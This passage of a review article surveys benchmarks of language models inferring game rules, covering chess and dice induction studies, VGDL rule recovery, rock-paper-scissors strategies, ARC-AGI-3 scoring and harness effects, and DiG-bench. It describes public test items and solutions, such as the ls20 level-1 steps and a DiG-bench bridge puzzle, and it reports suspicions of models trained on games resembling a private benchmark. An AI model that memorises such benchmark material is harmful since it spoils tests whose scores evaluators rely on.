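Most models scored above 90% on the ordinary rules. These scores are weak evidence of induction, because a model trained on text about chess can recognize a bishop from a diagonal move. Scores on the invented rules were much lower, especially for reasoning models. On the chess rule in the table, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. Jin and colleagues report similar gaps in the other three games.

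The two groups of models were not well matched. The reasoning group consisted of OpenAI's o3, Grok-3-Mini, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with only 32 billion weights, whereas the other group contained full-sized models. Size can't fully explain the result, because it also held for o3. GPT-4o was both tested and used as the judge, so the scoring may have favoured its own phrasing.

One of the paper's examples shows a deeper problem with the grading. A chess piece moves from c3 to f4. The true rule is to move in a straight line and then one square diagonally, so the piece went two squares right and one diagonally. The model answered that the piece moves in a straight line and then one square vertically, and the researchers counted this as an error. But the model's rule fits this move equally well, because three squares right and one up also ends on f4. The two rules allow almost the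 same final squares when the piece starts by moving sideways, so only a move that starts vertically would clearly distinguish them.

Other answers were misreadings that a check against the recorded moves would have exposed. For the rule that ends with two vertical squares, one model noted moves of 2 by 8 and 2 by 11 squares, calculated some distances and concluded that the piece could go anywhere within about 8 squares. But the 2-by-11 move covers more than 11. Another answer for the same rule was that the piece lands on squares whose column and row add up to a prime number, although the move the model had just examined ended on e4, and 5 + 4 is 9, which is not prime.

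*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a later test with text games, grades stated rules more leniently. It gives one point for partly recognising a rule's structure and two for identifying the rule, and it separately measures how efficiently the model completes tasks that depend on the rule. On 99 answers, its language-model judge agreed with two human raters about as closely as they agreed with each other, so grading by a language model can evidently work. Whether a stated rule matches the true rule is still a different question from whether it fits the recorded examples.

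### How errors enter a chain of thought

Jin and colleagues explain their result with a simple mathematical model of reasoning. Let y be the right answer and m(k) the language model's belief after step k, both treated as points in space. At each step the model asks itself a smaller question, answers it, and gets a piece of evidence g(k), which shifts its belief:

g(k) = α(k) × (y − m(k−1)) + ε(k)

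m(k) = m(k−1) + γ(k) × g(k)

Here α(k) lies between −1 and 1 and measures how well the question is aimed, ε(k) is a random error in the answer, and γ(k), between 0 and 1, is the weight the model gives to the new evidence. Subtracting y gives the error e(k) = m(k) − y:

e(k) = (1 − γ(k) × α(k)) × e(k−1) − γ(k) × ε(k)

With γ = 0.5 and a well-aimed question, α = 0.8, the error shrinks to 60% of its previous size, plus some noise. With a misleading question, α = −0.2, it grows by 10%. A model that keeps asking about prime numbers when the rule is about directions therefore gets further from the truth with every step, a problem that a model answering at once doesn't have.

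The paper goes on to claim, as a theorem, that the expected squared error always falls to a minimum and then rises, so that every problem has a best number of steps. The paper's own formula doesn't bear this out. If α and γ are constant and the noise has variance σ², the formula for the expected squared error after N steps is

E(N) = b × ρ^(2N) + C × (1 − ρ^(2N)), with ρ = 1 − γα and C = σ²γ² / (1 − ρ²)

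where b is the squared error at the start. For a positive α, this is a weighted average of b and C in which the weight moves steadily from b to C. It can't fall and then rise. With b = 4, σ² = 1 and the well-aimed question above, the values are 4, 1.69, 0.86, 0.56 and so on, down towards 0.39. The proof treats the noise as piling up without limit, but every later step also shrinks the noise from earlier ones. Extra steps in this model eventually become useless, and they do harm only if the steps themselves get worse, for example because later questions build on an early false idea. That may well happen in real chains, but the mathematics assumes nothing of the kind.

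The evidence from actual chains is more useful. Two annotators sorted the failures of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok 3. The ranges below cover all combinations of the three models and four games:

| Error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Asking misdirected questions | 3–14% |
| Using arithmetic where it doesn't belong | 40–61% |
| Generalising from too few cases | 10–29% |
| Making up a rule with no support in the record | 11–26% |
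| Reasoning well but stating the wrong conclusion, or stopping at the wrong point | 1–8% |

It is strange to count arithmetic as the main mistake when several of the invented rules for cards and dice involve prime numbers, odd and even numbers, or averages. The category makes more sense for chess, where a model that computes straight-line distances is not using the rules for how pieces move.

Jin and colleagues tried three remedies, all without retraining. The first was a template that had the model list the pieces or cards, propose rules and then check them. The second was a worked example with reasoning in words and no arithmetic, and the third was a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together, they raised accuracy on the first three invented rules in chess and dice by 20–40%, and the reasoning models then did better than the non-reasoning ones in most games. The combination did not always beat the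 best single remedy.

This improvement suggests that the problem was more the lack of checks on the reasoning than the reasoning itself. However, the new prompts also contained hints. The template suggested looking for "a prime number sequence", and the worked example mentioned alternating colours, both of which occur in the invented rules. Part of the gain may have come from these hints making the right rules seem more plausible.

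All eight models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### Recovering the rules of a whole game

In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2026), the model had to produce a game's complete rulebook from a record of play. The researchers grouped 80 small arcade games by their descriptions and picked one game from each of nine groups. Each record contained the player's actions and ten frames, each showing the screen as a grid of text.

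The recovered rules were written as a file in VGDL, the Video Game Description Language. A VGDL file has four parts: one lists the kinds of object, one assigns each object a symbol for drawing levels, one defines what happens when two objects collide, and one defines how the game ends. The collision part contains most of the transition rules. For instance, one line makes the player step back after walking into a wall.

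Before asking for rules, Jiwatode and colleagues tested whether models could match a record to the right game, given descriptions of the candidates. A compressed version of QwQ-32B was right about 77.5% of the time, and the smaller Qwen3-8B about 74.7%. Qwen3-8B scored roughly 80% with descriptions written by an expert but only 45% with descriptions it had written from the games' names alone. It evidently knew little about these games from training, which makes contamination less of a worry. Models often confused two games about digging through caves with falling boulders, possibly because, as the researchers point out, ten frames may not include the events that distinguish them.

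They then compared two ways of writing the rules. In the direct method, the model analyses the objects in the grid and writes the VGDL file. In the other, it first writes a structural causal model, which is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, and then translates the graph into VGDL. They gave four language models the true rules and both attempts, without indicating which method had produced which, and had them choose the attempt closer to the true rules. The table shows how often the four models chose the attempt that began with a causal graph. The remaining comparisons include some ties.

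| Given along with the record | Qwen3-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7% | 58.8% |
| VGDL's grammar and a sample file | 84.4% | 52.9% |
| The same, plus the game's name and description | 59.4% | 82.4% |
| The grammar and sample, plus descriptions of several games | 75.0% | 67.6% |
| The true file without its rules for collisions and endings | 37.5% | 51.5% |

The causal graph helped Qwen3-8B most when the model was given little other information, and hindered it when half of the file was already provided. Qwen3-8B was also one of the four judges, and it chose the causal version of its own output 81% of the time. The other three judges each chose the causal version 66.7% of the time.

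These figures show which of two attempts was better, but both could be badly wrong. The study also scored how close the recovered rules were in meaning to the true ones, with 1 being identical. Qwen3-8B's direct method scored 0.736 with the record alone and 0.725 when the researchers added the grammar and a description of that very game. A description should help a great deal, so the measure is probably too crude to detect correct rules. None of the measures involves running the recovered game to see whether the same actions produce the same frames, which would test the rules directly. Jiwatode and colleagues call better measures a critical next step.

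Even the record-only condition gave the models some help. The grid in a sample record is made up of words such as "wall", "box" and "hole", and a model can guess a lot about the game from these words before anything moves.

### Naming a strategy and continuing it

Underdetermination cannot explain a model's failure to identify a rule if the record contains enough evidence to do so. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rock-paper-scissors to create such records. The model sees 100 to 1,000 rounds between two players and has to identify each player's strategy from a list in the prompt. Sixteen strategies choose moves at random with fixed probabilities, though three of these always play the same move. Others react to earlier rounds, for instance by copying the opponent's last move.

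Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, a player who copies the opponent's previous move also plays each a third of the time, so its totals look like those of a player who chooses at random. The order of the moves distinguishes them, because a random player would match the opponent's previous move ten times in a row with a probability of only (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049. A conventional program that picked the strategy most likely to have produced the record was right for every record, whatever its length.

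All seven model set-ups that the researchers tested were worse at identifying reactive strategies than random ones, although for GPT-5 the difference could have been chance. Longer records generally made the models less accurate. A player following Bayes' rule would get more accurate with more evidence, so the models were not following it.

Wang and colleagues also had four of the set-ups write the next 1,000 rounds, and checked each move against the true strategy. Models followed a strategy better when they had named it correctly, but naming it correctly did not guarantee that they would follow it. A continuation could also look realistic when the model had not found the rule. In 41.8% of 282 cases with the wrong strategy, the proportions of rock, paper and scissors were within two percentage points of the correct ones.

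A mistake early in a continuation changes what the right move is later on. The researchers therefore ran another test, in which the model always saw the true history and predicted only the next move:

| Model | Next moves right when it had named the strategy correctly | Next moves right in all cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 66.7% | 52.5% |
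| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |

Without reasoning, DeepSeek got a third of the next moves wrong even after naming the strategy correctly, although the strategies were as simple as copying. With reasoning, it made almost no such mistakes. This comparison is fairer than the one by Jin and colleagues because it tests the same model with and without reasoning. The two papers' results can both be true. Jin and colleagues asked the model to think up a rule, while Wang and colleagues tested whether the model could choose from a supplied list and apply its choice. Reasoning may be better suited to the second task, or the newer model may reason better.

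Strategies that depend on the last two rounds were harder. DeepSeek with reasoning still named them well but followed them less reliably. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the game with a random sequence of As, Bs and Cs, in which the last n letters determine the probabilities for the next. Models usually made some use of the history when n was between 1 and 4, but most failed when n was 8. There are 3^8 = 6,561 possible histories of eight letters, more than a record of 2,048 letters can contain, so the record left much of the rule undetermined. Even so, a program that only counted what had followed each history did comparatively well. The models didn't consistently succeed even when the prompt included the true probabilities, so inferring the rule was only part of their difficulty.

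### A few turns of history in place of the rules

For some agents, the record is their own last few moves, collected as they play. *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this record could replace a statement of the rules in four games that the agent sees as images. One group of agents saw only the current screen, a second also saw the last two or four screens and actions, and a third had this history plus the rules in the prompt.

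In 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles together, and FrozenLake, where the player crosses ice without falling into holes, agents with history alone did nearly as well as agents that also had the rules. In Minesweeper they did better than agents with both, possibly because the player can already learn a lot from each revealed number. In Sokoban history helped, but agents without the rules still did clearly worse. The consequences of a bad push may only show many moves later, when the push is no longer among the last few actions.

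Meng and colleagues describe this as implicit rule discovery, but they trained the agents on these same games by reinforcement learning, and their results are reward curves from that training. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored close to zero on 2048 and FrozenLake before this training. Each round used 256 complete games, so an agent had many chances to learn the rules through weight updates. Agents that saw only the current screen had the same training and did much worse, so the history clearly mattered. This may be because it showed whether the last action had worked, which is useful even to a player who knows the rules. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model without this training could infer the rules of 2048 from two or four moves.

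### The ARC-AGI grid puzzles

The best-known test of inferring a rule from fixed examples is ARC-AGI, devised by the researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in enclosed areas or continuing a pattern. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, as tests of "passive fluid intelligence", in contrast to the interactive ARC-AGI-3.

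Many rules fit a few pairs of grids, just as many fit a recorded game. ARC-AGI avoids part of the grading problem by grading only the final grid, so a solver can use any rule that gives the right output. It still matters which rules seem natural. People can solve all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without prior training, so they evidently agree well enough with the puzzle designers about which rules are natural, and a successful program has to share that sense.

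Programs have recently become very good at inferring a rule from recorded examples. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 test in the 2026 contest, whose results came out on December 4. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Four teams in 2026 passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize with systems that run offline.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which used the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several agents independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Testing provides a check that the chess answers above lacked, because a program that fails to reproduce the examples is certainly wrong.

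These scores come from systems that specialists built for the contest. In each track, one of Frieder's two selected entries for ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3 used weights further trained by reinforcement learning. The scores show that software built around a language model can now infer most rules of this kind from a handful of examples. They are weaker evidence about how a model would do on the same puzzles with a plain prompt.

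## Working out a game's rules by playing it

When a record of play fits several rules, a player who can act can try moves that tell them apart. In the five-cell game, one press of L distinguished a mark that swaps the controls from one that sends the player back. But the player has to decide which presses are worth making and remember the results. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well AI systems do this.

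### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the previous action or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. They learn that they have won a level only when the next one appears.

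The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide, or that one shape can be inside another. A language model can therefore use little of the background knowledge that helped it in Crafter. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels add mechanics and combine them with earlier ones.

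Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The announced human score of 100% therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

### From the first press to a solved level

The opening screen of ls20, one of the public games, shows a maze with several small shapes in it, a row of purple dots and three red squares. In *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) asked ChatGPT to describe this screen. ChatGPT misidentified the player and mistook the red squares for window buttons.

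Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) describe the rules of an early version of ls20 in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*. Under those rules, a player could solve the first level like this:

| Action | What happens | What the player can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Press an arrow key | One shape moves, and the row of dots gets shorter | That shape is the player, and the dots count the remaining steps |
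| Walk to the exit door | The level doesn't end | Reaching the door is not enough |
| Walk onto another object | The key changes shape | This object transforms the key |
| Transform the key until it matches the door, then return to the door | The next level appears | The key has to match |

In the notation of the five-cell game, the moving shape and the changing key are evidence about T, and the new level is evidence about G(s). The first trip to the door didn't bring the player closer to winning, but it ruled out the simplest goal. If the steps run out, the level starts again.

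The player's new rule is still incomplete. Level 2 adds objects that refill the player's supply of steps, and from level 3 the key must also have the right colour, though nothing in level 1 shows that colour matters. In the early version's last level, the player sees only part of the maze. A model can also start from a completely wrong idea. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the arcade game Breakout.

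Other games have different kinds of hidden rule. In ft09, small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026). The player changes tiles by clicking, and can click on any of 4,096 cells.

A person sees these screens as pictures, but in the foundation's tests a language model gets them as text. When Sawtell-Rickson wrote programs to solve parts of two games, 80% of the code dealt with reading the screen. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, limits models on ARC-AGI-3. Its system gives the model a list of objects and some guesses, with a way to test each one. In one game, it gives a 75% probability that a white bar shows how many moves remain, and suggests taking any action to see whether the bar shrinks.

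The foundation disagrees that perception is what limits the models. It cites the game variant that Claude Opus 4.6 could play only with a specially built harness, even though the screens came in the same format with or without it. But the harness let the model process its history with Python code, which may well have helped it read the screens.

### Scoring by the number of actions

A program can win some levels without inferring their rules. Rudakov and colleagues wrote one that keeps a map of every screen it has seen and heads for the nearest untried action. Given 4,000 actions per game, it solved ten levels on three private games from the early version. Random actions solved six, and a system in which GPT-4.1 wrote code to play the games solved five. The program did badly from level 3 of ls20 onwards, where there were too many states to explore.

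To penalise this kind of blind search, the foundation compares the number of actions with a human's. It calls the measure relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. The human baseline h for a level is the number of actions taken by the middle person among those who completed it, or by the slower of the middle two. If the model takes a actions, *ARC-AGI-3* gives the level's score as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

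A level that takes a human 10 actions and the model 20 scores (10/20)² = 0.25. If the model took 100 actions, the level would score 0.01, and an unfinished level scores 0. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one. The foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the human, when the level would score at most about 0.04. This also prevents the model from reaching later levels.

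The cap of 1.15 limits the reward for beating the baseline, in case a model finds a shortcut that wins a level in two actions. The paper's formula squares the capped ratio, which allows a level score of up to 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.

Later levels count for more, because level l has weight l. If a game has n levels and the model completes the first k, the game's score is

E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1 × S(1) + … + n × S(n)) / (1 + … + n) )

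Suppose a model completes three levels out of five, with scores of 1, 0.25 and 0.64. The game's score is then (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64) / 15, or 22.8%. The first part of the formula sets an upper limit of 6/15, or 40%, however quickly the model finishes those three levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Most people score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%. This is because the baseline leaves out people who failed the level, and squaring the ratio further lowers the score of anyone who used more actions than the median person. Because of the squaring, a low score doesn't always mean that a model failed to find the rules. A model that completed every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%.

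### From 0.26% to 100% in eight months

The March announcement gave frontier AI a score of 0.26%. The technical paper lists launch scores for four models, from 0.10% for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. These official scores come from 55 of the private games. The foundation calls these games semi-private because it has to send them to AI companies' servers to test the companies' models.

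Most early scores used the foundation's standard harness. Since September, the foundation has also published results with a provider adapter, a harness that uses each developer's own system for managing the model's memory.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
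| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later standard-harness scores come from Faisal. ARC Prize's results page lists one score per model but not the harness used. Its figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores that Faisal reports, so its 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter score too. The same page lists 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

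Opus 5 made the largest gain before September. It completed five public games that no model had beaten before, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes to strong logical reasoning. ARC Prize had little time to test the model and ran it only at high reasoning effort, not at the maximum. GPT-6 Astra did better still and used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

This success is limited to a few models. On the results page, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on the fixed puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% and 2.6%. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are low partly because the scoring is harsh, but the results suggest that a model can infer rules well from evidence it is given and still do very badly when it has to collect the evidence itself.

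A good harness can make up for some of this weakness. In the foundation's 2026 competition, entrants had to run open models offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Frieder reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder's agents test an idea about the rules with a short series of actions, then write confirmed rules and rejected ideas to files that remain available when the context window fills up.

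### What the model remembers between moves

A reasoning model works out its next move in private reasoning, then gives a short visible reply. Under the standard harness, it gets back its earlier replies and screens, but not its earlier reasoning. The model's instructions state that it can keep information by including it in the reply. When the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 screens fit, even at one character per cell.

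The provider adapter also returns the model's reasoning from earlier turns. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces old turns with a summary (called compaction) instead of dropping them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the difference as notes the model selects versus a preserved reasoning state.

GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3 than its results in mathematics and commercial games would suggest. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the model had to work out each game afresh on every move, because it could see its earlier moves but not its reasons for them. When they turned on retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote only about a sixth as much text, since it no longer had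 to reinterpret the game each time.

OpenAI measured the two settings only in combination. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, separated them, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The adapter scored 63 points higher than the standard harness. The study then changed one part at a time:

| Change to the standard harness | Share of the 63-point gap recovered |
|---|---|
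| Summarise old turns, without inviting notes | 43% |
| Summarise old turns and invite notes | 86% |
| Summarise old turns and return earlier reasoning, without inviting notes | 100% |

Notes and retained reasoning seem to serve largely the same purpose, which is to carry conclusions forward. But each figure comes from one run per game, so the exact shares aren't very reliable.

GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that summaries matter a great deal. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". If the model did no private reasoning at that setting, retaining such reasoning could not explain the score.

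Lencevicius also ran a controlled test of why lost information is damaging. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saw a fact, carried out some routine steps and then had to choose the fact from ten options. With the full history, it was right in all 200 trials. When the harness had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again, it did so and was right every time. When the model could not look the fact up, it was right in 15 trials, about what guessing would give. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, except that it gave no answer where GPT-6 Luna guessed.

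A game always shows the player some information, but the player has to remember the rest or test for it again. In the five-cell game, the screen always shows where the player is, but not whether the controls are swapped. A player who has forgotten can press L and see what happens, but this uses up an action. In ARC-AGI-3, repeating experiments lowers the score, and a model that has forgotten what it learned on level 1 can't go back to that level. Since each level builds on earlier ones, forgetting does more harm as the game goes on.

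Better memory also made the tests cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's run with the adapter cost $18,817 and scored 99.9%, while its run in the standard harness cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. More reasoning lowered the cost in the standard harness. The medium-effort run there cost $48,090, because the model took more actions and so needed more calls, and it scored only 38.6%. With the adapter, the score stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% from medium to maximum effort.

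### Which score measures the model

The foundation argued at launch that a future general intelligence should not need outside help with an unfamiliar task, since the members of the public who came to its testing centre did not. It therefore gives every model one short prompt and no tools, which also keeps conditions equal for all developers.

OpenAI replied that no test measures a model in isolation. Its models learn in training to use their earlier reasoning, and its products let them do so. On this view, the standard harness tests a version of the model that hardly anyone uses. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports another complaint that the foundation tested OpenAI's model through an older interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's interface already offered.

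François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's argument. He ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. Using different settings for different developers could make comparisons less equal, but Chollet thought this was acceptable as long as the foundation reports the settings and costs clearly.

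The adapter score is better evidence than the standard score of whether a model can infer rules by playing. The adapter contains no strategy for the games or information about their rules. It preserves what the model has already worked out, just as human players remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes for itself before its reasoning disappears. A model can be poor at this useful skill and still be good at finding rules.

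The standard score is useful for comparing models under identical conditions, though those conditions may suit some models better than others. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness but about two points lower on the foundation's results page.

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came from a clearly better model as well as an adapter that let it use more of its ability, so Constantin's headline goes too far in crediting the harness alone. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction but reached only 38.3%, on the easier public games. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol.

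Constantin is right, however, that a comparison made widely at the launch was misleading. It set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Opus 5 in July has a similar flaw, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private ones.

More elaborate harnesses have produced still higher scores on the public games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a memory system and instructions for modelling the game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 99% for Claude models that write the rules as programs. A system can also succeed on these games without inferring anything. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% by replaying recorded human moves,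 and it excludes scores on the public games from its official ranking.

### Training on similar games

A model is very unlikely to have memorised solutions to the private games. These games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different mechanics, so knowing the public games should help only a little. There is still some risk that the semi-private games will leak, because every official test sends them to the companies' servers. The foundation reserves another 55 games, which it calls fully private, for the competition, and very few partners have access to them.

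But a private test set doesn't rule out that a model has practised on games of the same kind. A developer could generate many small grid games, have a model play them and train it on the successful attempts. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Such practice can help even when the test games are new, as the earlier experiment with 22 puzzle games showed.

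Some suspected that Opus 5 in particular had been trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic developed it after the benchmark's format had become public and has not explained its improvement on the benchmark. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. It improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and did about as well as Kimi K3 and Fable 5. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games.

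Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8, despite its much lower overall score, had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had also improved outside ARC-AGI-3, though by much less. The difference suggests that some of the improvement is specific to games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but doesn't show how much, since the two benchmarks use different games and scoring.

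Publishing the games was not enough to make models good at them. The game ls20 had been public since July 2025, yet GPT-5.5 scored 0% on it in 2026. Deliberate practice on many similar games, or better reasoning in general, is a more plausible cause of the later gains than the release of 25 examples. The scores can't separate these two explanations, but they do show that the best models can now work out the rules of particular games they have almost certainly never seen, usually with fewer actions than the median person.

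## Separating failure to find the rules from failure to use them

A lost game doesn't show which part of the task went wrong. In the five-cell game, a player who never infers the swap gets the same score as one who knows about it but plans badly. So does a player who misreads the screen, for example by mistaking the ~ for its own position.

### Playing with and without a rule card

Researchers can separate some of these causes by having a model play the same game with and without a rule card, a plain-language statement of the game's true rules. A card for the five-cell game might read: "The player wins by entering cell 5, which requires the key from cell 1. Entering cell 3 with the key swaps left and right." The card gives the model T and G(s), but not a plan. If a model loses without the card and wins with it, it could plan well enough but lacked the rules. If it loses both times, it has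 some other problem, and it may also have failed to find the rules.

The two results also give a rough estimate of how often the model finds the rules. Let f be the share of games in which it finds them, and u the share it wins once it knows them. Suppose it never wins by luck, and rules are no easier to find in games that are easy to plan. Then

share won without the card = f × u

share won with the card = u

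A model that wins 20% of games without the card and 80% with it would find the rules in 0.2 / 0.8 = 25% of games.

### Text games with hidden rules and goals

Battleday and colleagues designed DiG-bench so that finding the rules is the main difficulty. The screen in each of its 70 games is a short string of characters, usually on one line, and each action is a single character. The player has a limited number of steps per level and a limited number of lives, and isn't told what completes a level. Many games also have a sandbox, called creative mode, where steps don't count towards the level's limit. The sandbox usually starts from a different position, so a player can't work out a solution there and repeat it in the level. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, DiG-bench does not penalise exploration within the step limit.

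One of the public games shows what the sandbox is for. By the third level, the player knows that activating an n builds a bridge across a barrier, v. That level has a triple barrier, vvv, which the bridge is too short to cross. In the sandbox, the player finds that a bridge built while standing on a ~ is three times as long. By then the attempt at the level can no longer be won, so the player lets the steps run out and starts the level again. This time the player carries the ~ to the barrier, stands on it, activates the n and crosses to the goal.

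At least one person won each game on a first attempt, so the games are winnable. But many of the players came from puzzle communities and universities, and some games took them more than an hour, so the results don't show how a typical person would do.

Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, more than any other model in the minimal harness. Qwen 3.6 27B, the weakest, won one. Taking the best model's result for each game raises the total only to 57. The researchers sorted the games into seven tiers by how hard they were for AI, and the best-model total in the two hardest tiers was 9 out of 20. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, a newsletter about AI research, only Opus 5 and Fable 5 won any games in the hardest tier, with a success rate of 20%. Low scores in the hardest tiers are partly a result of the sorting, since a game that models often won would have gone into a lower tier. Most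 models also played each game only once.

General-purpose agent software did not help. On the top two tiers, Battleday and colleagues also ran models in programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which let a model run code and manage its own memory. Three models can be compared directly with their own results in the minimal harness: Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5. None of them did better with the extra software, although Opus 5 was running in Prime Agent, which had scored 95.5% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. (The harness that Zeng and colleagues built for writing rules as programs is more specialised than any of these.)

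A likely reason is that the minimal harness already gave models much of what had helped them in ARC-AGI-3. It returned their earlier reasoning where the provider allowed it, and most games fit in the context window. Gemini may also have been too weak for these tiers to show any benefit.

### Gemini with the rules in its prompt

To check that the games test rule discovery, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro play all 70 again with a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, but no strategies or sequences of moves. Gemini won 18 games without the rules and 69 with them. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of eight levels with the rules and two without.

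By the formula above, Gemini found the rules in about 18/69, or 26%, of the games. It almost stopped using the sandbox when given the rules, which is consistent with having used it to look for them. The result also fits Gemini's success on competition planning tasks, where the rules were stated too.

Battleday and colleagues did not test the stronger Opus 5 with the rules provided. But Gemini won all but one game when given the rules, so Opus 5 probably lost most of its 20 games because it didn't know the rules, not because the planning was too hard.

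DiG-bench also offers some evidence about misread screens. It rebuilds five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. Gemini completed every level of all five without being given the rules. It took 29 steps per level on average, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were nearly the same. This suggests that part of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty comes from its grids rather than its rules. The comparison can't show how large that part is, because some of the original puzzles are spatial and don't translate exactly into a line of text.

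### Drawing a path under unknown constraints

The Gemini experiment did not control for the effect of adding text to the prompt. The jump from 18 wins to 69 is too large for this to matter much, but a smaller gain might come from the longer prompt or an incidental hint. *Witness* added a control for this.

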